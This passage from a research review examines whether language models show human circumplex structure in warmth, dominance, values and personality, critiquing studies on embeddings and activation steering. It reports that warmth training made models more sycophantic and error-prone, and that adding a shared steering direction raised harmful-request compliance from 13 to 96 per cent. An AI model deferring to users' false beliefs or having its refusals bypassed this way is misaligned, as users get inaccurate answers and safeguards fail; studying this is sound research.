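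In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose a more controlled approach, in which researchers would set an agent's warmth and dominance independently, each to a chosen level such as 50 out of 100. They are especially interested in agents that are both very warm and very dominant, a combination that negotiation theorists recommend but people rarely sustain. Researchers could pair every type of agent with every other type to see whether complementarity appears.

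They note that a step from 60 to 70 in warmth may not equal a step from 70 to 80, that results may differ between models, and that a warm manner need not reflect a stable disposition like a person's. They also suggest checking the agents with questionnaires and human ratings. Measuring both warmth and dominance in every check would test the assumption the design depends on, that changing one does not change the other.

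### Training models to be warmer

The best evidence on such leakage comes from an experiment that was not about the circumplex. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations containing 3,667 answers. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each answer more warmly, with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user, and to keep the meaning and facts unchanged. They then trained five models on the rewritten answers: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

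They compared the originals with the trained versions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models had error rates of 4 to 35 per cent, depending on the task. Warmth training added 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. (The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst conditions.)

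They also added personal remarks or false beliefs to the questions, such as a user's guess that the capital of France is London. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An emotion of any kind | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference toward the model | 5.2 |
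| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last two rows come from a separate analysis, in which the gap was 6.8 points when the user added nothing. So about 4 of the 11 extra points in the false-belief row arise because the user stated a belief. The rest appear even when the user expresses no opinion, so those errors are hard to call deference.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls:

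- General ability: the warm models did about as well as the originals on a broad knowledge test and on school mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- Safety training: warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.
- Length: warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for this only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
- Cold training: they trained three of the models on the same conversations with answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Error rates changed by between 3 points up and 13 points down.
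- Prompting: asking three of the models to be warm, without training, had similar but smaller and less consistent effects.

The cold-trained models are the most important control because they suggest that training on these conversations does no harm by itself. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) object that a control trained on the original answers, with no change of tone, is also needed. They trained three models this way on 15,870 conversations from the same source, and the damage was at least as large as with warm answers. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on common misconceptions fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with both the original and the warm answers. They attribute the damage to the mismatch between long chats and short factual questions.

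This weakens but does not refute the claim that warmth itself makes models inaccurate. Mismatch should have hurt the cold-trained models too, unless the direct style offset it. Shi and colleagues also used almost ten times as many conversations, which may itself have done more damage. Their main test provides little evidence about deference, because their models gave the sycophantic answer in 94 to 96 per cent of cases before any training, which left little room for an increase.

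Another of their results does favour a link. They trained the models on examples closer to the test questions and measured how often the models stayed honest under pressure. Training on uniformly warm answers lowered honesty in all three models, for example from 0.50 to 0.27 in Llama. All three were more honest when trained on answers whose tone suited each task than when trained on uniformly warm ones. The answers with a suited tone included firm replies to users seeking agreement, so tone may not be the only reason for the difference.

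### Whether deference comes with warmth

If the circumplex fit model behavior, making a model warmer would leave its dominance unchanged. The model would correct users' mistakes as often as before, in kinder words. If it also deferred to users more often, it would be becoming more submissive as well as warmer, which would move it toward the unassuming-ingenuous segment, at 315°.

The results of warmth training look like a departure from the circle, but the experiment cannot establish this. The main text reports no measure of dominance, and the warm and cold training answers may have differed in dominance as well as warmth. Validating someone is more submissive than being direct with them, so the two sets of answers may differ along a diagonal of the circle, close to the agreeableness axis. If so, the result would fit the circle, because warmth and deference also increase together along that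 axis in people.

The warmth score also does not fully separate warmth from dominance. It measures how much more likely a text is after phrases such as "My friend said" than after phrases such as "The stranger said". The cold speakers include an examiner and a dictator, who have power over the listener, but the warm speakers include a mentor and an idol, who also have high status. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), which examines whether agreeable personas are more sycophantic, cannot separate the two axes either, because agreeableness combines them.

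Newer models show a link in the other direction. Making them firmer tends to make them colder, though evidently not in every model. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on conversations in which a user either seeks undeserved agreement or needs their feelings acknowledged. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A prompt to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but seven of them then failed more often to acknowledge users' feelings. On a smaller set of conversations, a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still had this side effect in two of four models.

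A model that moved clearly toward 315° would still fit the circle, because that angle represents warm and submissive characters. The circle would fit poorly if models moved along the same diagonal whenever someone made them warmer or more dominant. Warmth and dominance would then correlate negatively across versions of a model, and the circle would stretch into an ellipse.

### What a proper test would need

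A test needs separate ratings of all eight segments. A single scale from very submissive to very dominant, like the one Pielage and colleagues used, cannot record that a message is both, as when a speaker apologises repeatedly while insisting on their own plan.

Eight ratings would also distinguish between the two explanations of warmth training. The table shows the change each explanation predicts, as a multiple of the change in the warm-agreeable rating. The last column assumes that dominance falls by as much as warmth rises.

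| Segment | Warmth alone | Warmth with deference |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-agreeable | 1 | 1 |
| Gregarious-extraverted | 0.71 | 0 |
| Assured-dominant | 0 | −1 |
| Arrogant-calculating | −0.71 | −1.41 |
| Cold-hearted | −1 | −1 |
| Aloof-introverted | −0.71 | 0 |
| Unassured-submissive | 0 | 1 |
| Unassuming-ingenuous | 0.71 | 1.41 |

The warm-agreeable and cold-hearted ratings change equally in both columns, so a study that measures only warmth cannot tell the explanations apart.

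Raters should not know the prompt or the training, because their expectations may affect their ratings. Even when blinded, raters tend to let a good impression of one trait affect how they rate another. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), raising a chatbot's competence from minimal to medium raised its perceived warmth by 1.1 points, while the same increase in warmth raised it by 1.8 points. Competence differs from dominance, but perceived dominance could affect warmth ratings in the same way. One remedy would be to have each rater score a message on only one segment.

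The dialogues should also cover many situations. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) found that agents with high and low levels of a trait differed most in cooperative tasks such as breaking the ice, and less in negotiation. A test based only on friendly chat could easily miss dominance, which matters most when a model has to refuse or correct someone. *Seamless Interaction* (2025), a dataset of filmed conversations between people, could serve as a template because its prompts cover all eight regions of the circle. Models could act out the same prompts, and the same raters could score both the models and the people.

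That would test whether models can portray people who fit the circle. To test default behavior, researchers would have to drop the prompts and correlate the eight ratings across many situations within one model. An assistant that is warm in nearly all of them would vary too little for a circle to appear, so researchers would have to include situations where a cold reply is reasonable, such as abuse or attempted fraud.

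## Value structure in text embeddings, recognition tests and model activations

A model can encode how human values relate to each other without holding any of them. Researchers test for this encoding by comparing the vectors a model assigns to sentences about values, asking models to name the value in a text, and looking for values in a network's internal activations. The results of all three methods, like those of questionnaires, depend heavily on what the researcher subtracts before measuring similarity.

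### Text embeddings

An embedding model represents each text as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) applied five embedding models to the 57 items of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The method uses only the text of the items, not anyone's answers to them.

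Raw embeddings almost never give negative cosine similarities, even for items with opposed content, because the items are all short English sentences about what is important to someone. Suppose an item about power has the vector (10, 1) and one about universalism has (10, −1), where the first number represents the shared wording. Their cosine is 99/101, or 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1.

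Pellert and colleagues do the same with the whole questionnaire. They average all 57 item vectors, subtract that average from each one, and then average the three resulting vectors for each value. They call this method SQuID ("Survey and Questionnaire Item Embeddings Differentials"). With the best of the five models, the similarities of the 171 pairs of values correlated at 0.74 with those in Schwartz and Cieciuch's human data, explaining 55 per cent of their variance.

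The other four models did worse. The table shows how closely each model's value map matched the human one along its two axes after alignment, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column converts these figures to the mismatch scale used for the questionnaire maps, assuming both axes count equally.

| Embedding model | First axis | Second axis | Approximate mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
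| Gemini embedding | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| KaLM | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Jina | 0.37 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| mpnet-personality | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.84 |

The last model did no better than chance. Its developers had trained it on pairs of personality items and treated strong negative correlations, like strong positive ones, as a sign of relatedness, which would teach a model to place opposites close together. Even the best embedding map is slightly further from the human map than those Rozen and colleagues obtained by assigning values to personas.

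### Whether the subtraction is a form of centring

Pellert and colleagues treat each dimension of the embedding as if it were a respondent who had rated all 57 items. Subtracting the average item vector is therefore exactly the same as subtracting each respondent's average rating.

It therefore has the same side effect of lowering similarities whatever the items say. Even "I like tea" and "I like coffee" would become perfect opposites if they were the only two texts, so negative similarities are not evidence of bipolar opposition. The evidence is in which pairs are most negative, and the correlation of 0.74 reflects this. That correlation would be the same if every similarity were 0.5 higher, so it supports only circular order.

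Subtracting what all the items share also leaves some similarity between opposites, because they usually share a topic that most other items do not. For example, "I am meticulous" and "I am rather careless" are both about care. Pellert and colleagues tried SQuID on three personality questionnaires and found that it greatly widened the range of correlations between items, for example from 0.23 to 0.92 with Linq-Embed-Mistral. This does not show that reverse-keyed items ended up opposite forward-keyed ones, and the researchers call reverse-keyed items an unsolved problem for the method.

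### Which values models confuse

Recognising a value in a concrete situation is harder than comparing questionnaire items. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. Given the names of the values without definitions, each model ranked the three that best fitted each text. The twenty models that gave enough usable answers ranked the reference value first in 68.3 per cent of cases and in the top three in 89.2 per cent.

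The reference values came from two other models, and the study kept only texts on which those two agreed. This favours texts that are easy for models to classify. When two people labelled each text independently, they chose the same value only 62.4 per cent of the time. On the 611 texts where both people confirmed the reference value, the models' accuracy rose only slightly, to 70.6 per cent.

The mistakes say more about structure than the accuracy does. The chance figures below allow for each model's general preference for certain labels.

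| Position of the wrong answer on the circle | Share of errors | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the reference value | 50.9% | 24.4% |
| Two to four steps away | 42.7% | 64.8% |
| Opposite | 6.4% | 10.8% |

When models misidentified a value, they chose one of its neighbours about twice as often as chance would predict. They chose opposite values 0.59 times as often as expected, barely less than the 0.66 for values between neighbours and opposites. Models therefore treat neighbouring values as similar, but there is little sign that they treat opposite values as more different than other distant ones. Several small clusters of similar values would produce much the same table of errors. However, models mistook security for power 4.3 times as often as expected, which favours a circle, since these two values belong to different regions and are neighbours only because the circle closes.

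Some confusions run mostly one way. Models labelled universalism as benevolence in 29.5 per cent of cases, but benevolence as universalism in only 2.9 per cent. They tended to read a demand for everyone's welfare as kindness toward particular people. A map cannot represent this asymmetry, because the distance between two points is the same in both directions.

These errors also affect studies in which a model scores the values in other models' answers. If the judge often counts universalism as benevolence, the two scores will be related whatever the answers contain, and some of the resulting circle will come from the judge. The problem would be worse with a judge designed around the circle. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) describes a value detector that penalises combinations of opposed values but does not forbid them, because real texts can express tension or compromise. Such a detector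 may label texts better, but its labels could not serve as evidence for the circle. Other studies could copy a control from this paper, a circle with the nineteen values in random order.

### How researchers extract a value direction

While a network processes a text, each of its layers produces a vector for every word or piece of a word. These vectors are the network's activations. To find the direction for a value such as achievement, researchers collect texts that express it and texts that do not, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

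achievement direction = average activation with achievement − average activation without it

Anything the two sets of texts have in common cancels out, but the direction includes every difference between them. If the achievement texts are mostly about salaries and the others are about holidays, the direction partly represents salaries.

To check whether a direction affects the model's behavior, researchers add a multiple of it to the activations while the model is answering. This is called steering. If the direction represents achievement, the answers should express achievement more strongly.

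*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) extracted two directions for each of the ten values. Three small models answered 26,334 questions that people had asked chatbots, both without instructions and with a prompt to prioritize a certain value. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. This gave an unprompted direction, which is closest to default behavior, and a prompted one, which is closest to playing a persona. Both directions could be used to steer the models. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding a value's unprompted direction raised its questionnaire score by an average of 1.86 points on the six-point scale, and adding the prompted direction raised it by 2.44.

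### The circle in shared directions

Han and colleagues split each pair of directions into a shared axis and a difference axis. If the two directions are equally long, the shared axis is their average, and the difference axis runs from one to the other.

The ten shared axes lie close to a plane. In Qwen2.5-7B, two components explain 72.5 per cent of the variance among them, whereas ten unrelated directions of equal length would give about 22 per cent. Axes close to a plane can still be in any order around it, so Han and colleagues aligned them with Schwartz's circle and computed R² (1 minus the mismatch) for the four regions and for the ten values. They compared the results with those from random directions and shuffled value labels.

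| R² | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Four regions:** shared axes | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Random directions | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| **Ten values:** shared axes | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Random directions | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Four points fit a circle easily, so the good fit for the four regions is weak evidence of circular structure. Random directions also reach 0.53 or more, and their confidence intervals overlap with those for the shared axes in all three models.

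With ten values, the shared axes beat the average shuffle in every model, but they clearly beat random directions only in Qwen2.5-7B. The average shuffle is also a lenient standard, because individual shuffles vary a lot. If the maps are about as wide as they are high, roughly one shuffle in eight would fit the circle as well as Qwen2.5-7B's axes do, and one in five would fit as well as the other two models' axes. The shared axes seem to recover a rough grouping of values, with some circular order in the best case, which is weaker than Han and colleagues' claim that they recover the human structure.

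Part of that order may come from how the answers were sorted. An answer about volunteering can count as both benevolence and universalism, and two directions computed from many of the same answers will be similar. The axes would then reflect which values GPT-4o-mini tends to find together in advice.

The difference axes show no circle, and the results suggest this is because the axes for different values point in similar directions. Han and colleagues computed each axis by subtracting a value's unprompted direction from its prompted one, and the axes had an average cosine of 0.48. The direction they share appears to be mainly about following instructions. In an experiment where prompts pressed Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests, adding this shared direction raised the prompts' success rate from 13 to 96 per cent.

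A value prompt therefore seems to activate much the same representation of the value that the model uses without a prompt, and also to make the model more likely to follow instructions. The overlap in representations is good evidence that role-play and default behavior draw on the same knowledge of values. But a model can use the same knowledge in both cases and make trade-offs between values only when it plays a character.

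### When opposed values have similar directions

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, took more care to keep topics out of the directions. When they asked GPT-4o for texts with and without the value of security, the texts with it were full of words like "digital" and "financial", which hardly appeared in the others. They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each text so that the characters acted on the opposite value while the setting and sentence structure stayed as similar as possible. They trained a linear classifier on the activations to distinguish the two versions, and used the direction in which its score rises fastest.

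At layer 15 of Llama-2-7b-chat, values from the same region mostly had similar directions. Some opposed values, including security and self-direction, also did. Jin and colleagues conclude that language models do not replicate the human value system.

Another possible explanation is that Jin and colleagues appear to have compared the directions without centring them. If the texts that express a value generally describe more admirable conduct than the rewritten ones, all ten directions will share a common part. If that part were 1.5 times as long as the part specific to each value, two values with exactly opposite specific parts would have a cosine of 1.25/3.25, or 0.38. However, a common part alone would leave opposed values less similar than neighbours, so it cannot explain why a particular opposed pair stands out.

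The classifier may also matter. It gives more weight to features that reliably separate the two sets and less to features that vary for other reasons, so its direction can differ from the difference of averages even with the same texts. When Han and colleagues tried both methods on Qwen2.5-7B, their classifiers identified the values almost perfectly, but steering with the classifiers' directions raised questionnaire scores by only 1.72 points, compared with 2.41 for the difference of averages. Evidently, a direction that recognises a value well does not always change the model's answers most effectively.

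The similarity may also depend on the layer, since the heatmap that Jin and colleagues discuss shows one layer of one older model. Or it may be real. Security and self-direction also scored high together in models' ratings of realistic answers and in their advice on dilemmas, so these models may have learned to treat safety and independence as compatible.

### A comparison of extraction methods

In a more recent study, *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) varied the method and built about 26,000 examples for twenty values (Schwartz's nineteen plus objectivity). Each example has a question, an answer that expresses the value and a neutral answer. They subtracted the average of the twenty directions from each one, then compared the cosine between each pair of directions with the cosine of the angle between the two values on the circle. The subtraction was needed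 because people had written most of the value-expressing answers and a model had written the neutral ones, so every direction would otherwise contain the difference between human and generated text.

They tested seven steering methods. The table shows four of them on Qwen3.5-9B, with the rank correlation between the directions and the circle before and after instruction tuning. The last column shows how much more often the untuned model chose the value-expressing answer when steered.

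| Method | Before tuning | After tuning | Steering effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of sparse features (SAS) | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 |
| Difference of averages (CAA) | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 |
| Optimised for preferences (BiPO) | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 |
| Optimised for answers (OPT) | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 |

The first two methods compute directions from how activations differ between the two kinds of answer. The last two search for any vector that makes the model prefer the value-expressing answer. All four steer about equally well, but only the first two give directions with a circular order. A direction can therefore change a model's choices without having the expected relation to the other values.

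Abootorabi and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻¹³ for the best result. This assumes that the 190 pairs are independent, although they come from only twenty directions. A proper test would shuffle the value labels. A correlation of 0.51 would probably remain significant under that test, but the weaker ones are less certain to. Many of the source arguments also carry several value labels, so neighbouring values may share examples, as in the work of Han and colleagues. When Abootorabi and colleagues favoured arguments with a single label, the correlations fell but stayed significant by their test.

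With the difference of averages, the correlation rose steadily with size, from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 0.46 in the 9-billion-parameter one, as we would expect if the circle reflects knowledge that models gain from text. The correlation fell after instruction tuning with every method. Zhang and colleagues found a similar hint in their dilemma study, where power and universalism moved in opposite directions under pressure in an untuned model but not in its tuned version. If both results hold up, the circle is weaker in instruction-tuned models, which are the ones people talk to.

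### From knowledge to conduct

A circular arrangement of values in a model's activations shows that the model has learned how values relate in human text, but the same arrangement could exist in a model whose behavior never favors one value at the expense of another.

Steering experiments give more direct evidence about behavior because they change what the model does. Han and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B while it played text-based games that record unethical choices. Steering along the power directions increased power-seeking by 7 to 11 per cent, and steering along the benevolence directions reduced it by about 3 per cent. So steering toward two opposed values can have opposite effects on the same behavior. The experiment did not measure whether more power-seeking came with less care for others.

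Abootorabi and colleagues steered the model toward each of the twenty values and recorded how its choices changed on the other nineteen. When they used the directions that fit the circle, compatible values gained and opposed ones lost, which they describe as suppression of opposing values. But they had also centred these changes by subtracting the averages for each steered value and each measured value. If steering toward power raises most values by five points and universalism by two, universalism counts as having lost three. Each question also paired a value-expressing answer with a neutral one, so the model could choose more answers that express power without choosing fewer that express universalism. Only the uncentred changes could show suppression, and the test would be stronger if each question offered a choice between answers that express two opposed values.

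Steering is an intervention, and default behavior must be tested without one. Han and colleagues' unprompted answers would be suitable if someone scored each on all ten values, as with neutral advice on dilemmas. Human readers should also score a sample, since a scoring model that confuses neighbouring values could create part of the pattern. The activations recorded for the same answers would then show whether opposed values also exclude each other inside the network when the model gives advice without intervention.

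## Trait directions inside models: whether opposite traits are opposite vectors

Researchers compute a direction for a personality trait in the same way as one for a value, by subtracting one average activation from another. For extraversion, they usually have a model answer a set of questions as an outgoing person and then as a reserved one:

extraversion direction = outgoing average − reserved average

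Subtracting the outgoing average from the reserved average gives a direction for being reserved. This is the outgoing direction with its sign flipped, so the two are 180° apart whatever the texts contain. The same would be true of unrelated traits such as "outgoing" and "left-handed". A direction made from only the two ends of a trait therefore cannot show whether a model treats them as opposites. Testing this requires a third average, from text that expresses neither end.

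### Measuring each end against a neutral reference

With a neutral average, each end gets a one-ended direction of its own:

outgoing direction = outgoing average − neutral average

reserved direction = reserved average − neutral average

If the two ends are true opposites, the angle between the directions from neutral to each end will be close to 180°. Suppose activations have only two coordinates, with the neutral average at (0, 0), the outgoing average at (0.87, 0.5) and the reserved average at (−0.87, 0.5). The cosine of the angle is then about −0.5, so the directions are 120° apart. Subtracting the reserved average from the outgoing average gives a two-ended direction of (1.74, 0), which omits the second coordinate. That coordinate could represent having a marked personality of any kind, which both characters share and neutral text lacks. Steering toward both ends at once would move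 the model by (0, 1), as far from neutral as either end alone, whereas true opposites of equal length would cancel out.

More generally, if the ends lie at (d, e) and (−d, e), then

cosine = (e² − d²) / (e² + d²)

This formula has the same form as the one for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed questionnaire items, with e in place of response bias. When e equals d, the directions for the two ends are at right angles and look like separate traits.

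The result depends heavily on the neutral reference. Both subtractions use the same neutral average, so any sampling error in it shifts both directions the same way and makes them look more alike than they are. Using a separate half of the neutral texts for each direction would avoid this.

A model's default answers are also a poor choice of neutral text if the model is already close to one end of the trait. For example, a trait might be a single line with ends at 1 and −1, with the model's default at 1.2, just past the first end. Subtracting the default from each end gives one-ended directions of −0.2 and −2.2. The angle between these directions is 0°, even though the two ends are opposites.

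Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, do collect all three averages, but for another purpose. They want a personality score that changes less with the wording of the prompt than questionnaire scores do. They find the point on the line between the two ends that is closest to the neutral average, and use its position p to compute

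score = low-end score + p × (high-end score − low-end score)

In the example, p is 0.5, and it would still be 0.5 if the neutral average were ten times as far from the line. The method also limits p to between 0 and 1, so a default beyond the high end gets the same score as one exactly at that end. The score may well be stable, but the method assumes the two-ended line.

### What the conceptor studies found at each pole

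In *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) distinguish bipolar contrasts from unipolar ones. Comparing "This film is wonderful" with "This film is awful" gives a bipolar contrast, while comparing the first sentence with "This film lasts two hours" gives a unipolar one. They studied sentiment, political views and expressions of depression in five open models, so their results apply to personality only by analogy.

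They use a conceptor, a filter that keeps many directions in different proportions instead of only one. If the activations have variance r along a direction, the filter multiplies their component in that direction by r/(r + λ), where λ is a constant. Components stay almost the same in directions where the texts' activations vary a lot, and shrink toward zero in the others.

*Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), an earlier paper by the same group, reported results for sentiment in two Gemma models. The ten strongest directions from texts of both poles pooled together captured at least 95 per cent of the difference between the poles, while the ten strongest from either pole alone captured about 10 per cent.

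The later paper suggests that this gap comes mostly from the researchers' choice of origin. Subtracting the average of the positive sentences from each one leaves only the differences among them, such as whether they are about films or restaurants. In Gemma 2 2B, 20 directions from pooled texts captured 75.5 per cent of the sentiment difference in an unseen kind of review, compared with 52.3 per cent for positive texts alone and 48.4 per cent for negative texts alone. When all three sets had the same centre, the figures were 75.4, 78.1 and 80.2 per cent, so texts from either pole are enough to find the line between the poles if the midpoint is known.

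A different experiment, by Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues, is more informative about opposition. They changed the activations of held-out sentences and used a classifier to measure whether each sentence became a stronger example of its own pole. The table shows the average changes in standardised units.

| Intervention | Contrast used | Positive-pole sentences | Opposite-pole sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
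| Add the direction | Opposite pole | +0.294 | −0.294 |
| Add the direction | Neutral | +0.055 | −0.055 |
| Amplify with a conceptor | Opposite pole | +0.030 | +0.032 |
| Amplify with a conceptor | Neutral | +0.018 | −0.008 |

In the first two rows, the columns mirror each other because every sentence receives the same shift. The shifts in both rows have the same length, so if the positive, neutral and opposite averages lay on one line, the two directions would be identical and have the same effect. But the direction measured from neutral text had less than a fifth of the other's effect, so the neutral average must lie well off the line between the poles, as it does in the 120° example.

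The amplification results fit this too. Amplifying pushes each sentence further from a midpoint, so if opposite traits lay on a single line, a filter fitted to positive and neutral texts should also strengthen the opposite trait in sentences that express it. On average, it slightly weakened that trait. It strengthened both poles in only 7 of 30 conditions, whereas the filter fitted to opposite poles did so in all 30.

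The likely reason is that the sentences at both poles express an opinion, calling a film wonderful or awful, while the neutral sentences, such as one about watching a film in the evening, do not. Differences in wording may also contribute.

Neither pole is always easier to strengthen. In generated text, a one-direction filter produced a stronger expression of well-being in 61 per cent of cases and of depression in 52 per cent. With prompts, the figures were 50 per cent for well-being and 91 per cent for depression.

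### Ten directions for the Big Five

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted a separate direction for each end of the Big Five traits, ten in all, such as outgoing and solitary. Each direction had its own prompts for eliciting and suppressing the behavior. The directions for the two ends of a trait had strongly negative cosine similarity, which Feng and colleagues take as confirmation that the ends are opposites.

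Much of this opposition comes from the prompts. For example, the prompt for suppressing the "consistent" end of openness is a request for innovative and unconventional ideas, which describes the "inventive" end. The direction for "consistent" is therefore roughly consistent minus inventive, and the direction for "inventive" is the reverse. Using a request for an ordinary answer instead would have been a fairer test.

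The cosines between different traits are more informative, because nothing in the method requires them to be large. Feng and colleagues call the directions approximately orthogonal, but several pairs are far from it:

| Pair | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.75 | 41° |
| Outgoing and careless | 0.64 | 51° |
| Nervous and careless | 0.60 | 53° |
| Calm and careless | −0.71 | 136° |

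Calm and careless belong to different traits but are further apart than the two ends of the trait in the two-dimensional example. Feng and colleagues attribute such links to stereotypes in the training text, which portrays calm people as reliable too. Most of the pairs could also reflect a single contrast between good and bad qualities, but outgoing and careless don't fit this explanation because being outgoing is usually considered good. They are more alike in how they differ from a composed, methodical assistant.

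### The main dimensions of trait space

With many more traits, researchers can ask how many dimensions are needed to describe the directions. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) used scales such as "cowardly–brave" from a website where volunteers had rated about 2,000 fictional characters. They had Qwen2.5-7B act out both ends of each scale in ten situations, then subtracted the average activations for one end from those for the other. This gave directions for 385 scales.

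Geng and colleagues then compared the correlations between scales in the human ratings with the correlations between the model's directions. The two sets correlated at 0.77, and at 0.71 without pairs of near-synonyms. One component explained 37 per cent of the variance among the directions and another 22 per cent, whereas the largest component of 385 unrelated directions would explain less than 1 per cent. Scales such as "knowledgeable–ignorant" and "vague–precise" dominate the larger component, which they interpret as competence. The smaller component is warmth, with scales such as "friendly–unfriendly".

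These two dimensions have a long history in research on how people form impressions of each other. The interpersonal circle has a different pair of axes, warmth and dominance.

Some of the match comes from the human data. To get clear examples of a trait, Geng and colleagues told the model to be a named character known for it, and they chose the characters using the same human ratings. If the five most cunning characters are also among the five most ambitious, the two directions will be similar regardless of how the model represents cunning and ambition. Without character names, the correlation on a matched set of 220 scales fell from 0.775 to 0.635, which is still substantial. The study therefore shows that the model relates different scales much as people do, but it cannot show that the two ends of a scale are opposites, because Geng and colleagues computed each direction by subtracting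 one end from the other.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used characters instead of scales, having Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from reviewer and consultant to ghost and trickster. In each role, the models answered 240 questions under five prompts. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations separately for answers in which the model fully played the role and answers in which it did so only in part, so some roles gave two vectors, and each model gave 377 to 463 in total. They then subtracted the average of all the vectors and looked for the main components.

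The largest component ran from assistant-like roles, such as evaluator and analyst, to fantastical or theatrical ones, such as bard and leviathan. The roles' positions along it correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. A second analysis, with 240 traits, produced a similar component, with "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm" at one end and "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter" at the other.

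On a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme roles, each model's default behavior lay 0.03 from one end of the largest component. On the next nine components, it lay between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end, where 0.50 is the exact middle. The default assistant is therefore extreme on the largest component and moderate on the others, which is a serious problem for any study that treats default answers as neutral.

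The assistant axis, which Lu and colleagues define as the default average minus the average of the roles, is closer to a one-ended direction than to a human trait. A hermit, a pirate and a swarm have little in common except that they are unlike an assistant. Lu and colleagues found that steering the models moderately away from the assistant made them more willing to take on whatever role the prompt assigned, and that stronger steering often produced a mystical style. The share of the variance along this axis must also depend on the list of roles, which another language model helped to write. A list with more assistant-like roles, such as accountants, and fewer roles such as ghosts would probably give a smaller first component.

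### Why independent directions can still move several traits

In steering experiments, Big Five traits seem far from independent. In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) steered Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B toward the high and low ends of each trait, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. The table gives the difference in ratings between high and low steering for Llama. "Made orthogonal" means they first adjusted the five trait directions to be at right angles to one another.

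| Steered trait | Own change | Largest other change | Own change, made orthogonal | Largest other change, made orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.1 | −3.5 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | −3.0 (neuroticism) |
| Conscientiousness | 2.9 | −2.9 (neuroticism) | 2.9 | 2.6 (agreeableness) |
| Extraversion | 3.0 | −3.1 (neuroticism) | 3.0 | −2.5 (neuroticism) |
| Agreeableness | 3.3 | 2.8 (conscientiousness) | 3.7 | −3.1 (neuroticism) |
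| Neuroticism | 3.1 | −3.1 (agreeableness) | 3.2 | −3.1 (agreeableness) |

Steering the model toward openness lowered its neuroticism more than it raised its openness, and making the trait directions perpendicular made little difference. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that steering any one trait moves the model along a broader social axis.

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* (2025) seems to contradict this. In three model families, the directions for the Big Five were nearly independent, with an effective rank of 97 to 99 per cent, compared with only 85 per cent for an improvised list of traits. Effective rank measures how evenly a set of directions fills the dimensions available to it, and 100 per cent means that all the directions are at right angles. But directions can overlap somewhat and still score high, since five directions with pairwise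 cosines of 0.2 would score between 93 and 99 per cent, depending on how effective rank is defined.

The two studies mostly measure different things. Independence of directions is a fact about the vectors that researchers add, whereas interference depends on how the rest of the network responds to them. For small amounts of steering, the effect on a trait is roughly

change in trait = steering strength × (sensitivity vector · steering direction)

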